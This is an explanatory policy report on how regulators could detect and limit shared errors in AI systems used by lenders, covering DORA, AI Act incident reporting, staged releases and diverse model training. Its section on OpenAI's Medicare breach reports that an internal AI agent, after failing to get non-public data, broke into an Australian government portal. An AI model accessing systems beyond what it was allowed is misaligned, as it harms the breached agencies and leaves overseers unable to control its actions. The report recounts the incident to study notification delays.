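| Researcher access | Vendors open their data to approved researchers | Patterns nobody thought to report | Whatever vendors never recorded | For large online platforms in the EU |

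### Who depends on which supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for computing services, although the procedure for submitting it differs between countries, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* (2026).

The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the EU's regulators for banking, insurance and securities markets, used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. They considered how much the financial system relied on each supplier, whether that supplier supported important functions and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

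Regulators can inspect a designated supplier, demand information and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of its services. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list of designated suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries.

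OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although nearly nine in ten of the largest euro area banks use generative AI (The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026)). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable. A bank may also depend on one of these developers indirectly, by contracting with a software company that uses the developer's model.

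A register like DORA's would help a regulator warn lenders about a faulty update, but it would do little to help the translator, because a list of contracts doesn't show that a model penalises irregular deposits. Such a list is also a weak guide to which models behave alike, as Ross and colleagues found with AI traders.

### What a system is made of

A component list would show which base model a provider started from, what data the provider trained it on and which outside sources the system consults. Software companies already produce similar lists for ordinary code. Such lists became popular after December 2021, when researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and many companies could not tell which of their products contained the tool.

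Two common formats for listing the components of software now have fields for AI models and datasets. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to record any pre-trained systems they used and where their training data came from. But providers put this information in technical documentation that an authority sees only on request, so nobody can search it across providers. A searchable version could have helped explain why a model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answers almost every time.

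The lists would be less useful for common ingredients. If nearly every language model has trained on the same public web pages, listing those pages would not distinguish one model from another. A provider that builds on someone else's model also may not know what data it was trained on.

### Reporting incidents

Under DORA, a financial firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying a computing incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report on the cause within another month.

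The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents in the first year. Failures at suppliers or other third parties caused 29% of them. Small banks in the same group often share a supplier, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. Grouping the reports by supplier would show how many separate faults there were. The authorities plan to link the reports more closely to the supplier registers, but they will also need cleaner data, since some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered.

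DORA defines incidents as events that compromise a firm's computer systems and harm its data or services. A lending model that wrongly refuses freelancers is working normally in this sense, so no lender would have to report it.

Article 73 of the AI Act covers some harms of this kind by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns.

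A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the harm:

- 15 days after becoming aware of most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

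The first report may be incomplete. The two-day limit could apply to a discriminatory model that lenders use across Europe, but it would not help the translator, because refusing freelancers does not in itself breach fundamental rights.

Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, this duty formally began on 2 August 2026 but probably has no effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028.

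Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Linking outcomes without recording everyone

A regulator could estimate how many people are refused by every lender without collecting everybody's applications. Each lender would use the same secret key to turn an applicant's identity details into a code, then report only the applicants whose codes end in 00. The same 1% of people would appear in every lender's report. If each lender chose its own random 1% instead, hardly anyone would appear in two reports.

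With a million applicants, the sample would contain about 10,000 people. If 1% of applicants were refused everywhere they applied, the regulator would find about 100 such people, give or take 20. That is enough to notice a serious problem, but the regulator would miss people who gave up after one refusal.

### Testing systems together

Joint tests can use invented files instead of real applicants' records. EU banking law already requires something similar. Every year, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must run them on common test portfolios, and supervisors compare the results, mainly to find banks whose models underestimate their risks. With some changes, supervisors could use the same exercise to find errors that many banks share.

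Agreement between models does not alone prove a shared error, because two good models will often agree on the right answer. Ross and colleagues could allow for this because they knew the true value of the asset their models traded. A lending regulator would need repayment records, which exist only for loans that lenders made.

The test files should also change every year. If providers can train on a fixed set, their models will do well on those files and may still share errors on other files.

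### Letting researchers in

Bommasani and colleagues could study four million job applications only because the vendor agreed, and they call for new ways to enable independent research. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to ask a regulator to obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines for studies of systemic risks. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for companies that sell hiring or credit tools.

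Access of this kind is useful for finding problems that nobody has defined yet, because researchers can follow unexpected patterns, while incident forms cover only known harms. But a study takes years, so it is a poor way to catch a new fault quickly.

### Privacy, competition and security

Even coded records can identify people, because someone who has the key and a list of names can calculate everyone's code and look up who was refused. An independent body could hold the key and release only totals, and lenders could delete the codes after each year's count.

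Competition law is a more manageable obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Spanish register through which lenders shared customers' credit histories. It ruled that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if three conditions hold:

- the market is not highly concentrated
- the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied the information
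- every lender can use it on equal terms.

Sharing current prices or strategies is more dangerous. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software used landlords' private data to help them avoid competing on rent. Lenders should therefore send their cut-offs and test results to a regulator rather than to each other.

A central database is also a target. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A register that linked each bank to its AI models and their unrepaired faults would show an attacker where one attack could do the most damage. Regulators can reduce the risk by keeping the list of suppliers separate from the fault reports.

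### How OpenAI's notice reached Australia late

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister released in November:

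| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI's security team documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

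The direct harm was small. The portal contained aggregate figures on health spending, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. But the agency did not know about the weakness for 83 days, during which an attacker could have exploited it. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

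A rule like DORA's, which requires notice within 24 hours of a company becoming aware of an incident, would have meant the email was sent about four weeks earlier. It could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of its agents' past runs. It also would not have got the email read sooner once it was sent. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours. An agreed emergency contact would fix that at almost no cost.

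### Why detection is not prevention

A simple formula shows how much each kind of delay matters:

harm = deployers × decisions per day × excess error rate × days until the fault is fixed

The excess error rate is the share of decisions that the fault turns from right to wrong. If forty lenders each make 500 decisions a day and the excess error rate is 2%, they make 400 extra wrong decisions a day. Detecting the fault reduces that number only if somebody then fixes the model or stops using it.

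The days until the fault is fixed include the time needed to notice, report, diagnose and repair it. The table compares a sudden fault with a slow one that spoils only 0.2% of decisions but goes unnoticed for four years:

| | Sudden fault | Slow fault |
|---|---|---|
| Days to notice | 2 | 1,500 |
| Days to report | 20 | 20 |
| Days to diagnose | 5 | 100 |
| Days to repair | 3 | 180 |
| Total wrong decisions | 12,000 | 72,000 |
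| Prevented by reporting in one day | 7,600 (63%) | 760 (1%) |
| Prevented by explanations that halve diagnosis time | 1,000 (8%) | 2,000 (3%) |
| Prevented by tests that halve the time to notice | 400 (3%) | 30,000 (42%) |

Faster reporting helps most when a fault is easy to notice but the people who notice it are slow to tell anyone. A strict deadline does very little for the slow fault, which resembles the translator's problem, because nobody has anything to report for four years.

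Explanations can also help reviewers catch errors one at a time. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong decisions, harm falls by that share. Faster reporting does more good whenever:

days saved ÷ total days > *c*

For the sudden fault, reviewers would have to catch 63% of the errors to match the benefit of one-day reporting, which is more than experiments with explanations suggest they would catch. For the slow fault, they would need to catch only about 1%.

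The formula counts decisions but doesn't measure how badly they affect people. It also leaves out harm that continues after the repair, since a wrongly refused applicant stays refused until the lender reopens the case.

### Staged updates and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st value where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

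CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not start, so staff had to repair them one by one, which took days. Fast detection did not prevent the damage because the file had already reached customers' computers.

CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. Neither protection applied to this type of file, which the company sent to all customers at once so they could respond quickly to new threats. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files too, so most customers now wait longer for protection against a new attack.

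Staging works less well for a fault that doesn't crash anything. Suppose a provider gives a new lending model to one lender that makes 500 decisions a day and normally refuses 30% of applicants. Daily refusals vary by about ten through chance alone, so a fault that adds ten refusals a day would take nine or ten days to stand out clearly. By then the lender would have wrongly refused about 100 people, compared with about 4,000 if all forty lenders had received the model together.

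The provider could find the change sooner by running the old and new versions on the same applications and having someone examine every case where the results differ. But neither method would reveal a penalty for irregular deposits that was already in the old version.

### Automatic halts and fallbacks

An automatic halt limits damage before anyone knows the cause. A lender's software could stop issuing decisions whenever the day's refusal rate was more than three standard deviations above normal, which is about six percentage points for the lender in this example. This rule would catch a model that suddenly refused ordinary applicants, but would miss the fault that adds ten refusals a day. Across forty lenders, chance alone would trigger about 20 false alarms a year. A recession would also trigger the halt, just when many people needed loans.

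After a halt, the lender needs another way to decide on applications. Returning to the previous version of the model is the simplest option if that version still works. Replacing the model with staff is harder, because 500 decisions a day at 20 minutes each would occupy 21 people full-time. A lender that has dismissed its loan officers cannot replace them the same day, so it would do better to keep a simple scorecard ready.

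Two incidents in the European Supervisory Authorities' report show that a fallback doesn't always keep a service available. In February 2025 a rare hardware fault stopped the euro area's main system for large payments. Its operators switched to a second site, but payments were down for about ten hours, partly because the operators had to check the data first. In April, during a blackout in Spain and Portugal, backup generators kept the major banks' data centres running, but many customers could not reach them because access depended on telephone and internet networks that had also failed.

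### Training models to fail differently

Using different systems limits damage without halting any of them, because a person misjudged by one can try another. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold examine in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) whether a supplier with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

Suppose a supplier serves five lenders, and any model it trains has a 10% chance of misjudging a certain applicant. If the lenders share one model, there is a 10% chance that all five misjudge her. Training a separate model for each lender, each on its own full-sized dataset, would cut that chance to one in 100,000.

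How close one dataset can come to this depends on the source of the error. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees the records. If an unlucky choice caused the error, retraining on the same data with new random choices can correct it. Let *q* be the chance that one model misjudges the applicant, and let ρ limit how often a fresh dataset would change the answer about her if the random choices stayed the same. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets:

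chance that all *k* models misjudge her ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

With *q* = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Retraining doesn't help if the dataset contains nobody like the translator. Suppose one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 belongs to a rare group. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one from that group, and then all five models may reject its members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this no training method can avoid the need for more data. Collecting more data still may not help the translator, because lenders that refuse freelancers have few loans to them on record.

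Learning methods with a low ρ need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to split the data between the models. They interpret an earlier result as showing that two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed rate of joint error than one model trained on all the data and used twice. That result assumes that some available model would make no errors, which is unrealistic for lending.

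A supplier could still try this with its own clients and measure the results. The main obstacle is commercial. Each lender would have to accept a model trained on less data, and much of the benefit would go to applicants whom other lenders had refused.

### Whether transparency rules could make systems more alike

Compliance costs could push lenders towards the same few suppliers. If documentation costs €200,000, a provider with three clients spends about €67,000 per client, while one with 300 spends about €667. A bank that would have built its own model might instead buy one that is already documented. Official standards could have a similar effect if providers adopted the same methods because auditors already knew them.

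Direct evidence is lacking, partly because the AI Act's main duties haven't started. The closest comparison is with the GDPR. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that just after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors and tended to drop the smaller ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%. But the number of vendors recovered within months. The GDPR also restricts the use of data, so its disclosure requirements may not have caused these changes.

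Official approval of particular suppliers has had longer-lasting effects. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain credit rating agencies for use in its rules, and by 2000 mergers and slow approvals had left only three. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of American mortgages, required lenders to use one version of the FICO score for about two decades. In 2025 their regulator said it would allow a rival score. Neither policy was a transparency requirement, so these cases are better evidence against lists of approved models than against disclosure.

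Under the EU law on banks' test portfolios, the corrections supervisors require to a bank's model must not lead to standard or preferred methods or cause herd behaviour. The AI Act's standards could include a similar safeguard by letting providers prove their results in different ways instead of rewarding the use of a single method.
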